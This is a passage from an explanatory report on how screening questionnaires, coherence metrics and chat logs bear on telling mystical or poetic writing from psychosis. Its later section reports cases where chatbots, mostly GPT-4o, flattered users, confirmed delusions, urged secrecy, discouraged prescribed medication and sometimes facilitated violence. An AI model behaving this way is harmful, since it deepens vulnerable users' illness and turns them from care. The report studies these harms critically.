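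Conventional and unconventional believers also scored differently in Austria. For *Psychotic-like experiences in non-clinical subgroups with and without specific beliefs* (2023), Hinterbuchinger, Koch and colleagues gave the PQ-16 to 159 people. They recruited 41 Christians mainly through Catholic churches, 43 believers in esotericism and the paranormal mainly through a fair in Vienna, and 75 sceptics mainly through a society for critical thinking. The Christians and the sceptics both averaged 3.4 true answers. The esoteric believers averaged 6.9, high enough that a typical member of that group would have been given a psychiatric interview in The Hague.

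Esoteric believers were much more likely than the others to report sensing an unseen presence, seeing things that other people can't and watching faces change, but they were no more distressed by what they reported. The researchers did not interview anyone, so they could not say whether these people had really had such perceptions or were expressing beliefs common in their circle. The online "spiral" communities presumably resemble the visitors to the fair more than the Catholic congregation, so high scores among their members would not be surprising.

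### People who have voices and visions but need no care

Patients and well people had similar totals of unusual experiences in the UK study that *The victimisation experience schedule* also draws on. In *Clinical relevance of appraisals of persistent psychotic experiences*, Peters, Ward and colleagues (2017) asked 84 patients and 92 well people how they made sense of these experiences, and sorted the answers into eight kinds of explanation, allowing for several per person.

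Among the patients, 46% included other people in their explanations, compared with 8% of the well group. Normalising explanations, which treat the experience as an ordinary part of life, were more common in the well group (80% against 27%), as were supernatural explanations (67% against 35%). On a five-point scale for danger, where 1 meant completely harmless, the typical patient rated the experience 4 and the typical well person rated it 1. The well group also felt more in control.

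The groups did not differ in whether people thought the source lay outside themselves. A line such as "I am the reed the fire speaks through" puts the source outside the speaker, but on this evidence that matters less than whether the speaker thinks the fire means harm.

People might explain their experiences differently simply because the experiences are different, so the researchers gave everyone, including 83 controls, the same three odd experiences. In one, participants memorised a playing card on a screen, and the computer seemed to read their minds by removing that card, but it had actually replaced all the cards. In another, a phone app made it look as though the experimenter had guessed their choice. In the third, they heard their own name through headphones as if it came from outside their head. On all three tasks, patients gave more threatening explanations than the well group,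 which did not differ from the controls.

This is better evidence than a single interview, though the groups differed in other ways. Two-thirds of the patients were men, compared with about a quarter of the well group, and the patients' average IQ was 85, compared with 105. People could also come to expect harm after years of illness and several hospital admissions. The finding on supernatural explanations deserves particular caution because 82 of the 92 well people came from specialist sources such as psychic and spiritualist forums.

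Only 11 of the 84 patients had a mood disorder, the group of diagnoses that includes bipolar disorder, and most of the rest had schizophrenia. The results therefore provide little evidence about mania. This gap matters for mystical writing because someone with mania may find their visions wonderful rather than threatening.

### Poets and artists

*Schizotypy and mental health amongst poets, visual artists, and mathematicians* (Nettle, 2005) measured schizotypy, a set of traits in the general population that resemble features of schizophrenia. The 501 participants filled in a 104-item questionnaire with four scales that measure unusual experiences (including hallucinations and magical thinking), introvertive anhedonia (lack of enjoyment), disorganised thinking, and impulsive nonconformity.

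| Group | Unusual experiences (mean) | Lack of enjoyment (mean) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No treated psychiatric illness | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Schizophrenia | 12.3 | 9.4 |
| Bipolar disorder | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Serious poets, not professional | 13.9 | 6.1 |
| Professional poets | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| Serious visual artists, not professional | 13.6 | 6.7 |
| Professional visual artists | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| Mathematicians | 5.5 | 8.7 |

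Serious poets and artists reported about as many unusual experiences as people with schizophrenia, but they enjoyed life more. Nettle concluded that artists share patients' unusual thinking without the loss of pleasure and motivation. The study included only 13 people with schizophrenia and 11 with bipolar disorder. Many of the patients were recruited through a charity whose members were generally in remission, so people during an episode might have reported far more unusual experiences than the poets.

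Lack of enjoyment is an unreliable sign in either direction. The mathematicians scored nearly as high on it as the people with schizophrenia, while the people with bipolar disorder scored close to the serious poets. As in the work on voices, the measure that separates schizophrenia from healthy eccentricity does little to separate bipolar disorder from it.

Among the serious poets, 54% reported treatment for a psychiatric condition, mostly depression or anxiety, compared with 36% of the non-poets. Nettle found that the difference in unusual experiences between the two groups remained after allowing for illness. The recruitment was too uneven for these percentages to describe poets in general. A far larger Swedish study of about 1.2 million people, summarised in *Creativity and schizophrenia spectrum disorders across the arts and sciences*, found no raised rate of psychiatric disorder in artistic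 and scientific occupations, except for an 8% excess of bipolar disorder.

Later studies of artists fit Nettle's pattern. *The expression of schizotypy in the daily lives of artists* followed 41 artists for a week and found high scores for unusual perceptions and ideas but not for the withdrawn, joyless side of schizotypy. Another British team surveyed 294 poets anonymously online, 92% of whom had published their work, according to Discover's *Is there a relationship between poetry and psychosis?*. The resulting paper, *Investigating psychotic traits in poets*, reports that poets who called their style avant-garde had more unusual experiences and more symptoms of bipolar disorder. Style may therefore be a weak clue to the writer's traits. But these were mostly working poets describing themselves, and a trait score is not a diagnosis or evidence that someone is in crisis when they send a poem.

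### Does distress separate the well from the ill?

Distress looks like the most useful measure in the study of Hare Krishnas and Druids, and Savill and colleagues thought counting it might improve screening. But when Loch and colleagues scored the PQ-16 by distress in São Paulo, the scores separated high-risk people from the rest less well than a plain count of symptoms did, although the margins of error overlapped.

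The two results may be compatible, since the studies compared different people. Distress helps explain who becomes a patient, because distressed people seek help or others seek it for them. The high-risk group in São Paulo had not sought help. Loch and colleagues suggest that people who lose touch with reality can also lose the judgement that something is wrong, and so feel no need to worry. On that view, a frightened message should raise concern, but a calm one is only weak evidence that the writer is well.

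There is less evidence for preoccupation, and it is hard to interpret in writers, because a poet finishing a book may think about one subject all day, as may a monk on retreat. These studies add little evidence about functioning, since their well groups, too, were chosen partly for managing without care.

### What does not carry over to a chat

Nobody can score a poem on these questionnaires, because they rely on a person understanding and answering questions about their own life, such as whether they hear voices. Someone who writes "the water is singing our names" hasn't answered such a question, so counting the strange images in a poem doesn't produce a questionnaire score.

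Missing information is just as hard to interpret. A person who leaves a PQ-16 item unmarked could at least have said yes, but a poem that never mentions voices doesn't show whether the poet hears them. The Peters inventory also relies heavily on ratings of distress, preoccupation and conviction, which require follow-up questions.

An assistant could ask the screening questions, but the published accuracy figures come from people who had agreed to screening or research. A user who wanted help with a stanza and got sixteen questions about hallucinations might give up, joke or lie. Even in a study, the way questions are asked may affect the answers. Loch and colleagues suspected that talking to an interviewer had inhibited some of their participants.

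The PQ-16 would also be unsuitable for detecting an emergency, because it has no item on lost sleep, raised mood, suicidal thoughts or plans to hurt someone. The sender of version C, who has been awake since Tuesday and intends to take another person into the water on Friday, could report both facts without raising their score.

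## Can the wording alone reveal psychosis?

Disorganised thought distinguished patients from well people better than visions or unusual beliefs did, and it is also the sign most likely to show in the writing itself. Clinicians have long rated disorganised speech by listening to it, and for about twenty years researchers have tried to measure it by computer. Both methods work to some degree on interview answers. Poems are harder to assess because poets deliberately break the rules of coherent speech.

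### Thought disorder and its poetic lookalikes

Psychiatrists use the term "formal thought disorder" for a disturbance in how a person connects ideas, whatever the ideas are about. They infer it mainly from speech. In 1979 the psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen defined its varieties for what became the Thought, Language and Communication scale. A clinician using the scale listens to a patient talk and rates each variety. Four of these varieties have close counterparts in poetry.

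| Sign | What the clinician hears | Poetic device | Example of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derailment | Ideas slip onto a loosely related or unrelated track | Parataxis, or statements side by side with no connecting words | A haiku that sets a crow on a branch beside an autumn dusk |
| Incoherence | Words within a sentence do not add up to a meaning | Ambiguity and broken syntax | E. E. Cummings's "anyone lived in a pretty how town" |
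| Neologism | A new word whose origin nobody can work out | Coinage | Lewis Carroll's "slithy", from "lithe" and "slimy" |
| Clanging | Sound, not meaning, determines the next word | Rhyme, alliteration and puns | Gerard Manley Hopkins's "dapple-dawn-drawn Falcon" |

Andreasen's definition of a neologism suggests that a writer's ability to explain strange wording can help distinguish creative writing from a sign of psychosis. A poet can often say what a strange word or a sudden jump is for. Carroll could explain "slithy", for example, and Humpty Dumpty does so in *Through the Looking-Glass*. But a reader has to ask for the explanation, and some good poets can't explain their best lines.

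Connecting words may offer another clue. *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* reproduces a patient's speech that is full of "when", "then" and "namely", although the reasoning doesn't hold. After remarking that the listener looks stupid, the patient says, "Therefore, I already have conned you." Poets who use parataxis leave out the connecting words and trust the reader to supply the connection. Prose that is full of "therefore" but has no argument may be more worrying than a series of unexplained images. But writers can also produce such prose deliberately, as Samuel Beckett did in Lucky's long speech in *Waiting for Godot*.

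Striking metaphors and originality seem to be poor evidence of illness. *Expressive pragmatic language in mood and psychotic disorders*, a meta-analysis of 47 studies published in 2026, found very strong evidence that patients' speech was less coherent, but no good evidence that they were worse at producing metaphors. *A meta-analysis and systematic review of creativity in schizophrenia* found that people with schizophrenia scored about 0.6 standard deviations lower than controls on originality. These are average test results, so someone who is ill may still write well.

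### How a computer scores coherence

The usual computer measure treats coherence as similarity of meaning between neighbouring phrases. Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, calculated it in these steps:

1. A program reads a large body of text, in this case educational materials, and gives each word a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Words that tend to occur together get vectors that point in similar directions.
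2. The program splits a transcript into phrases and averages the word vectors in each phrase.
3. It takes the cosine of the angle between each phrase vector and the next. For vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

4. It averages these cosines over the transcript, or finds the lowest one, which marks the most abrupt jump.

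Researchers then read a low score as a loss of coherence. The four lines of version D show how this scoring applies to a poem. Suppose each line gets only three numbers: one for light, one for the household, and one for water and sound. The values below are invented but roughly fit the words.

| Line | Light | Household | Water and sound | Cosine with next line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| I am the reed the fire speaks through. | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
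| Seven lamps go out on the ninth night. | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Sister, open the door. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.32 |
| The water is singing our names. | 0 | 1 | 3 | |

The average is 0.40 and the lowest value is 0. By comparison, four plain sentences with the values (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0) average 0.90 and never fall below 0.80: "The hall lamp went out. My sister lit a candle by the door. She opened the door. Our mother was home." By this measure the poem is badly incoherent, although a reader can easily picture a frightened household at night. The jump from the lamps to the sister lowers the poem's score most, but it also gives the poem much of its tension.

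The lines get the same score in version A, where the sender is drafting a chapbook, and in version C, where the sender hasn't slept since Tuesday. The sentences in version C that should cause alarm are written in plain, orderly prose.

Bedi and colleagues checked their measure on chapters from six classic books, including *Moby-Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*. The score fell further as they shuffled more sentences. So the measure responds to disorder in a text, but it would respond equally to deliberate disorder, such as the pages William Burroughs cut up and rearranged.

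Similarity scores can also mislead by being higher for scrambled text than for a coherent sentence. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026) reports an average similarity between neighbouring words of 0.160 for "A fox jumped over the tree" and 0.194 for the scrambled version, "fox tree jumped over the a".

### Early attempts to predict psychosis

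The measure became well known because it seemed to predict who would develop psychosis. Bedi and colleagues interviewed 34 young people in New York, all at clinical high risk, for about an hour each. They followed most of them for two and a half years, and five developed psychosis. Three features of the interviews separated all five from the other 29: the lowest coherence between neighbouring phrases, the length of the longest phrase, and how often the speaker used words such as "which" and "that". The researchers reported 100% accuracy, compared with 79% for ratings from a standard clinical interview.

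Five cases are very few. The 79% was also easy to beat, since predicting that nobody would fall ill would have been correct for 29 of the 34 people, or 85%.

The researchers drew the smallest solid shape that enclosed the 29 well people in a space with one dimension for each feature, and predicted psychosis for anyone outside it. They describe testing this method by leaving out one person at a time, redrawing the shape and checking where that person fell. But a solid shape has at least four corners, and anyone at a corner will fall outside the shape once they are left out. A perfect score on that test therefore looks impossible. The 100% presumably describes how well the shape fitted the people the researchers used to draw it.

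Some of the same researchers then studied a larger group of 59 high-risk young people in Los Angeles, 19 of whom became psychotic within two years (Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues, 2018, *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis*). The participants had retold a story and made up a new one. Most of their answers were too short for comparing sentences, so the researchers compared words a few places apart. Lower coherence, more variable coherence and fewer possessive pronouns together predicted who would become psychotic with 83% accuracy, compared with 68% for predicting that everyone would stay well.

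When Corcoran and colleagues applied this model to the New York interviews, it classified 79% of people correctly. It identified three of the five who fell ill and wrongly flagged five of the 29 who didn't. Predicting that nobody would fall ill would have been correct more often, but the model is more useful because it finds some of the cases. It also distinguished 16 patients with recent psychosis from 21 healthy people with 72% accuracy.

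Much of the evidence for the method still comes from these results. *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Carrió and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies and gave figures of 79% to 100% for predicting psychosis, but only three of the studies had specifically tested prediction. Two of those were the ones just described, which share the New York interviews. The third reached 90% partly by counting words about voices and sounds, which measures what people talked about.

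### Later tests

Later findings support the idea that psychosis can affect wording. *Natural language processing methods are sensitive to sub-clinical linguistic differences* compared 20 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder to 11 controls, and found larger jumps between the patients' sentences even though clinicians' ratings of thought disorder did not differ between the groups. *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia* describes a study of 197 people in a first episode of psychosis, in which those whose speech derailed had lower coherence scores.

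Findings on coherence are mixed. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, three studies found lower coherence in people at risk than in healthy controls, one found that most people at risk spoke much like the controls, and one found higher coherence. *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks*, published in 2026, compared 104 Japanese patients with 101 controls and found that the patients' words were closer together in meaning. This measure, combined with two features of Japanese grammar, separated the groups well. In that sample, an assistant that treated low similarity as a sign of illness would have been more likely to flag the controls than the patients.

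*Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures* (Tan, Lieu and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 young people in Singapore at high risk of psychosis. Each had 45 seconds to present themselves for a "most interesting person" competition. The coherence of their speech did not differ significantly between those who became psychotic, those who recovered and those who stayed at risk. Those who became psychotic did speak more slowly than those who recovered, with more pauses and interjections, but most of these differences would not show in typed messages.

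He and colleagues tested whether the computer measures track coherence at all. They calculated 131 measures for about 6,300 English, Danish and Chinese texts that experts had rated for coherence. Only six measures agreed with the ratings in all three languages, mostly weakly. The traditional measure, the average similarity of neighbouring words, was not one of the six. The most consistent was perplexity, which is high when the next word is hard for a language model to predict. Poetry that avoids clichés will tend to have high perplexity too.

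In the same study, human raters who did not know anyone's diagnosis read descriptions of pictures by 94 people. They rated people in a first episode of schizophrenia as clearly less coherent than healthy people, but found no clear difference for those at high risk. Among the patients, less coherent speech correlated with stronger delusions (−0.42), but this leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in delusions unexplained. The raters agreed with one another only moderately well about the picture descriptions, and would probably agree less about avant-garde verse.

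Nearly all this work used speech that researchers had prompted with an interview, a picture or a story. Someone describing a picture is normally trying to be clear, so confused speech suggests a problem. A poet may not be trying to be clear, and none of these studies tested poems.

In *Reduced speech coherence in psychosis-related social media forum posts*, Plank and Zlomuzica (2024) analysed more than a million Reddit posts, the nearest thing to messages sent to an assistant. Posts in forums about schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and dissociative identity disorder were the least coherent, while those in forums about anxiety, depression and obsessive–compulsive disorder were relatively coherent. So some difference may persist in ordinary writing. But this is a difference between averages, and people who post in a schizophrenia forum don't necessarily have schizophrenia, since relatives post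 there too.

### Written accounts of visions, drugs and schizophrenia

Oxman, Rosenberg and colleagues (1988) compared mystical and psychotic writing directly in *The language of altered states*. They collected 66 autobiographical accounts of schizophrenia, hallucinogenic drugs or mystical ecstasy, along with 28 accounts of other important personal experiences, and counted words in 83 categories, such as religion or illness. The four groups differed on 49 categories. The 13 that differed most were enough to assign 84% of the accounts to the right group, well above what guessing among four groups would achieve.

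According to SCRC's *Mystical Experience*, writers with schizophrenia emphasised illness and deviance, drug users emphasised altered senses, mystics emphasised religion and spirituality, and the control group emphasised coping and relationships. SCRC concludes that content can therefore help with diagnosis.

That conclusion goes too far for an assistant's purposes. People writing an autobiography have usually decided what happened to them. Someone who decided it was schizophrenia will naturally write about hospitals and being ill, while someone who decided it was an encounter with God will write about God. The word counts may mostly reflect the author's own interpretation. A person in the middle of a religious delusion would probably use the mystic's vocabulary, and mistaking the delusion for mysticism would be serious. The 84% may also be too high, because the researchers chose the 13 categories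 for how well they separated these same accounts.

Small collections of text also produce accidental differences in wording. *Psilocybin-Induced Mystical-Type Experiences are Related to Persisting Positive Effects* compared 21 reports of full mystical experiences on psilocybin with 14 reports of experiences that fell short of one. The words most distinctive of the mystical reports included the expected "Universe" and "infinite", but also "dad", "purple" and the abbreviation for magnetic resonance.

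### Poets who died by suicide

Wording might still reveal danger even if it can't reveal psychosis. In *Word use in the poetry of suicidal and nonsuicidal poets*, Stirman and Pennebaker (2001) used a program that counts words by category to compare about 300 poems by nine poets who had died by suicide and nine who had not. Those who died by suicide used more words about the self and fewer about groups of people.

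UT Austin News' *The language of poets could serve as linguistic predictors of suicide* (2001) adds that the two groups did not differ in their use of sad or happy words, and both used more positive words than negative ones. Watching for gloomy poems would therefore not have helped an assistant tell which of these poets were at risk.

The poets' extra use of "I" appeared throughout their careers, not just in the period before death, so at best it reflects a lasting trait and can't show whether someone is in danger now. Lyric poetry and prayer also normally use the first person, and the "I" in a poem need not be the poet.

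The sample is small, and some of its labels are uncertain. The researchers counted Randall Jarrell among the suicides, although he was hit by a car and the coroner ruled his death accidental. The comparison group included Osip Mandelstam, who survived throwing himself from a hospital window in 1934. It also included Robert Lowell, who was repeatedly hospitalized for mania, so these word counts could hardly serve as a test for mental illness in general.

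*Predictive Linguistic Markers of Suicidality in Poets (2018)* reports 86% accuracy in telling suicidal from non-suicidal poets, but that is the best result from several classifiers, again on poets whose deaths the researchers already knew about. Short samples from living people have been less informative. *Acoustic and language analysis of speech for suicidal ideation among US veterans* examined recordings that averaged 71 words, about the length of a chat message. Several features seemed to differ between suicidal and non-suicidal veterans, but none remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number tested.

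### Christopher Smart and "Jubilate Agno"

The English poet Christopher Smart spent most of the years from 1757 to 1763 in a London hospital for the insane and then in a private madhouse. While confined he wrote "Jubilate Agno" ("Rejoice in the Lamb"), a long unfinished poem of praise that includes a famous passage about his cat Jeoffry. Almost any crude test of wording would flag the poem as a sign of psychosis. Smart leaps between Bible characters, animals and his own affairs, and at one point assigns groups of rhyming words to musical instruments, such as "sing ring string" to the harp.

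The leaps often have a logic that is easy to miss. Many lines begin with "Let" and many others with "For", and the two sets were separate when the poem was first printed in 1939. In 1954 the scholar W. H. Bond published an edition that matched many of them in pairs, like the call and response of a psalm. In one pair, the "Let" line is about rejoicing with an owl that understands what it professes. A pun links it to the "For" line, which is a prayer for the professors of Cambridge, where Smart had been a fellow. Part of the apparent disorder came from the arrangement of the pages, which would have lowered a coherence score calculated from the 1939 text.

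None of this proves that Smart was well. Scholars still disagree about how ill he was, and a skilled poet can still write skillfully while ill. He probably also wrote much of "A Song to David" in confinement, and its stanzas are strictly regular. If he wrote both poems during the same troubled years, their very different styles can't be a simple measure of his state of mind.

The line in Christopher Smart's "Jubilate Agno" that would interest a psychiatrist most is one of the plainest: "For I blessed God in St James's Park till I routed all the company." It refers to something Smart did. He prayed aloud in public and pressed others to join him, which was one reason people thought him mad. His friend Samuel Johnson disagreed with the decision to confine him, arguing that Smart's infirmities did no harm to society and that he would as soon pray with Smart as with anyone else. Johnson was judging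 Smart's conduct and whether it endangered anybody, so he didn't need to settle what the verse meant.

### How much weight wording can bear

Wording is most informative when it doesn't serve the writer's evident purpose. A refund request that turns into unrelated phrases is more worrying than a poem that does the same, because the reader knows what a refund request is for. A marked change from someone's earlier messages also deserves more weight than a style that has always been strange.

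Wording can point to a problem without identifying its cause. Dufor (2025) notes that most linguistic markers, taken individually, are not specific to schizophrenia. Alcohol, drugs, tiredness or writing in a second language could also make a message hard to follow. If someone who wrote clearly an hour ago suddenly can't form a sentence, the cause might be a stroke.

Orderly wording is only weak evidence against psychosis, since a person can describe a delusion in faultless prose. For a short poem that arrives with no comment, like version D, style should barely raise or lower an assistant's estimate of the chance of psychosis. A language model that reads a whole conversation can use more information than a coherence score captures, but only if the conversation supplies the context that the poem lacks.

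## What do cases of AI-associated psychosis show about warning signs?

Weeks of conversation may reveal more about a writer's health than a short poem, which reveals little. Since 2025, psychiatrists and researchers have been able to read some chat logs shared by patients with AI-associated psychosis and their families. This term refers to delusions or psychosis that arose or worsened during intense chatbot use, but it does not imply that chatbot use was the cause.

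### Five patients

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms. A. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant, but she had never been psychotic or manic. She understood well how language models work. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

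She stayed up a second night, pressing the chatbot for information and urging it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later, she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated, speaking fast and sure that she could communicate with her brother.

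Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling by air, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and spent three more days in hospital. She had lost sleep before both episodes, but she had also been taking the stimulant and using the chatbot heavily, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most.

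Ms. A's case was worrying because she wanted real information about a real man who had died, and she hadn't slept. Someone who read only the phrase "magical realism", which is a literary style, might have taken her for a novelist.

In August 2026, Danish psychiatrists described a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Three months before his admission, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over about four weeks of intense correspondence, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, "the Herd", with roots going back to the beginning of the universe. He thought it could help Europe withstand American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT confirmed these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who wouldn't understand.

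Eight weeks before his admission, his family had noticed that he was elated, unusually talkative and sleeping less. Shortly before the admission, he spent two days roaming the grounds of the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave. He then contacted several politicians to offer his help.

His doctors were unsure whether he had an acute psychotic disorder or mania. They settled on mania with psychotic symptoms only months later, when they read the chat log and saw how grandiose he had been, which their interviews had missed. He also told them that he had still been psychotic when he left hospital on the fifth day, but had known what to say to get out. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

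The psychiatrists agree with the patient that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, but this is hard to know. He was finishing a thesis while several relatives were seriously ill, and bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood in people with no psychiatric history.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes the patient whose language came closest to mystical writing. A man in his thirties took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours in six nights. He felt he was having a creative and spiritual awakening and wanted to leave his job for a career in music. ChatGPT told him he was joining "a lineage of artists, prophets, weirdos, and genius misfits". It advised him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it also discouraged him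 from taking the antipsychotic that doctors prescribed in the emergency department. He refused it, citing the chatbot's advice, and the doctors then detained him under mental health law. Shah and Morrin think the recreational drugs were a more likely cause of his illness than the chatbot.

During the conversation he asked whether his experiences were real and what mania was. ChatGPT replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". He was severely manic at the time. Clinicians do count a critical attitude toward one's own experiences as a healthy sign, but an assistant should not treat one question about whether an experience is real as strong evidence that the user is well.

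The other two patients were younger. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a man of 19 who thought that coded messages online were guiding him on a "mission". He avoided drinking water for fear of dissolving the messages. His illness had begun before his heaviest chatbot use, but he then began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip doses of his medication. After his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and agreed with him on limits to his chatbot use, his delusions weakened over about three months.

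*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital after a week without sleep, with grandiose delusions and hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. She probably also had a viral infection, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She was eventually diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

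According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), people in the cases reported so far typically have delusions, more often grandiose ones, and less often have hallucinations or disordered thought. A program that scored their messages for coherence could therefore miss many of these people.

The speed of decline also varied. Ms. A was hospitalized roughly two days after her first questions, while the Danish man's decline took weeks and the girl's took months. An assistant that looked for signs of crisis only in very long conversations would have been too late for Ms. A.

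### What hospital records add

Case reports describe only patients whom doctors found interesting enough to write about. Researchers in Denmark looked for less selected evidence by searching nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients' records from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The largest group was 11 patients with delusions, followed by six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. Fewer than five had mania or a related state.

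In Aarhus University's *New research*, lead researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard calls the 38 patients the tip of the iceberg. That is plausible because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots, but the study can't establish how many cases were missed or whether chatbots caused the harm. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Privacy rules kept the researchers from describing individual cases, so the study is evidence of a problem but doesn't show what its early signs look like.

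Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a larger American study of the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, among whom AI-associated psychosis was rare. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, adds that 61% of the cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Many of those affected would therefore have had no previous diagnosis of psychosis to mention to an assistant.

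### Nineteen chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about the conversations themselves. It studies the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. These people or their families supplied the logs through a survey, journalists, or the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

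The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes, labels for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. They applied most codes at a score of 7 or higher, but those about suicide and violence needed at least a 9.

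The code for delusional thinking covered sincere belief in something impossible or extremely implausible, and excluded fiction, jokes, figurative language, astrology and common religions. So Gemini had to judge whether the user meant what they wrote, which is the hardest part of reading mystical text.

On this measure, 15.5% of user messages were delusional. Metaphysical themes, such as awakening, souls and the sacred, appeared in 19.3% of user messages and 41.7% of chatbot messages. An assistant checking such a conversation for signs of illness should therefore remember that it may have written much of the strangest text itself.

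Six of the 19 logs involved rituals, some of which had little to do with worship. One user invented a greeting to check that the chatbot was still the same being, and another pasted the same message, worded like an incantation, into conversation after conversation to preserve the chatbot's personality. A novelist who uses a chatbot to voice a character might paste in a similar message every day for purely practical reasons.

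Two users produced a lot of religious writing. One had conversations about the drug DMT, perceived misdiagnoses of mental illness, and discoveries in mathematics and physics. This user then tried to found a church and wrote extensively as a prophet who would unify figures from different religions. The attempt to found a church is stronger evidence of belief in the prophecy than the writing is, although mentally well people have also founded churches.

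The other user began with stories about cosmology and developed a new form of mysticism through them. The user asked the chatbot to play a prophet and help write mystical texts, as any fantasy writer might, but eventually identified the chatbot with one of the mystical beings in the texts. An assistant could not have predicted this from the first story, but it might have noticed the change when it happened.

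### How reliable the coding was

Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Gemini was wrong in nearly two of every five flags for violence, even though it was given the whole message and some context.

The researchers also checked 560 messages sampled across all the codes, with three people rating each. Gemini missed eight of the 191 cases that most raters identified, but it raised 116 false alarms. People also found the judgement difficult. For the delusional thinking code, all three raters agreed on only 13 of 20 messages. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the model tell role-play from sincere statements, but still advise using it only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

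Some figures in the paper are inconsistent. The abstract presents the 15.5% as a share of all user messages, but it is an average of the 19 users' individual rates. If users sent about half the messages, the share would be roughly 14%, so the difference is small. The rate of flattery or excessive agreement in chatbot messages is more than 80% in the introduction but more than 70% in the results. The number of users who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot is given as both 19, which is all of them, and 15. These can both be correct, because the 15 are the users who did so in at least five messages.

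A more important discrepancy is in how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence after a user expressed violent thoughts, which the researchers report as 17% in one place and 33.3% in another. The lower figure is probably an error, since 16.7% is the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence. But neither figure is reliable, because in the sample check the raters agreed with only three of Gemini's ten flags for chatbots facilitating violence.

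### The signs that recur

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases in less detail. It analyses 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, 95 by people writing about themselves and 90 by people writing about someone else, usually a relative or partner. Pairs of clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Of these, 18 had religious themes and 17 had technological-spiritual or mystical themes. At least 67 of the 102 had neither, so an assistant that watched only for mystical language would overlook most of these people.

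The table gives counts of six signs across the five patients, the 19 chat logs and the 185 reports. The counts for the logs are based on the researchers' short summaries of each user, except the isolation count, which is based on Gemini's flags.

| Sign | Five patients | 19 chat logs | 185 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | 3 clearly; the Danish man uncertain | Not coded | 29 |
| Isolation | 3 | 16 users mentioned it at least five times | 105 |
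| Claims moving from image to fact | 1 (Ms. A) | 3, including an attachment to a screenplay character | Not coded |
| A mission | 3 | 4 | Not counted here; 58 of the 102 delusional reports involved grandiose beliefs |
| Treating the AI as divine | None clearly | 2 clearly, 2 possibly | Not coded; 47 of the 102 involved belief that AI was conscious |
| Acting on the belief | 3 | At least 3 | Not coded |

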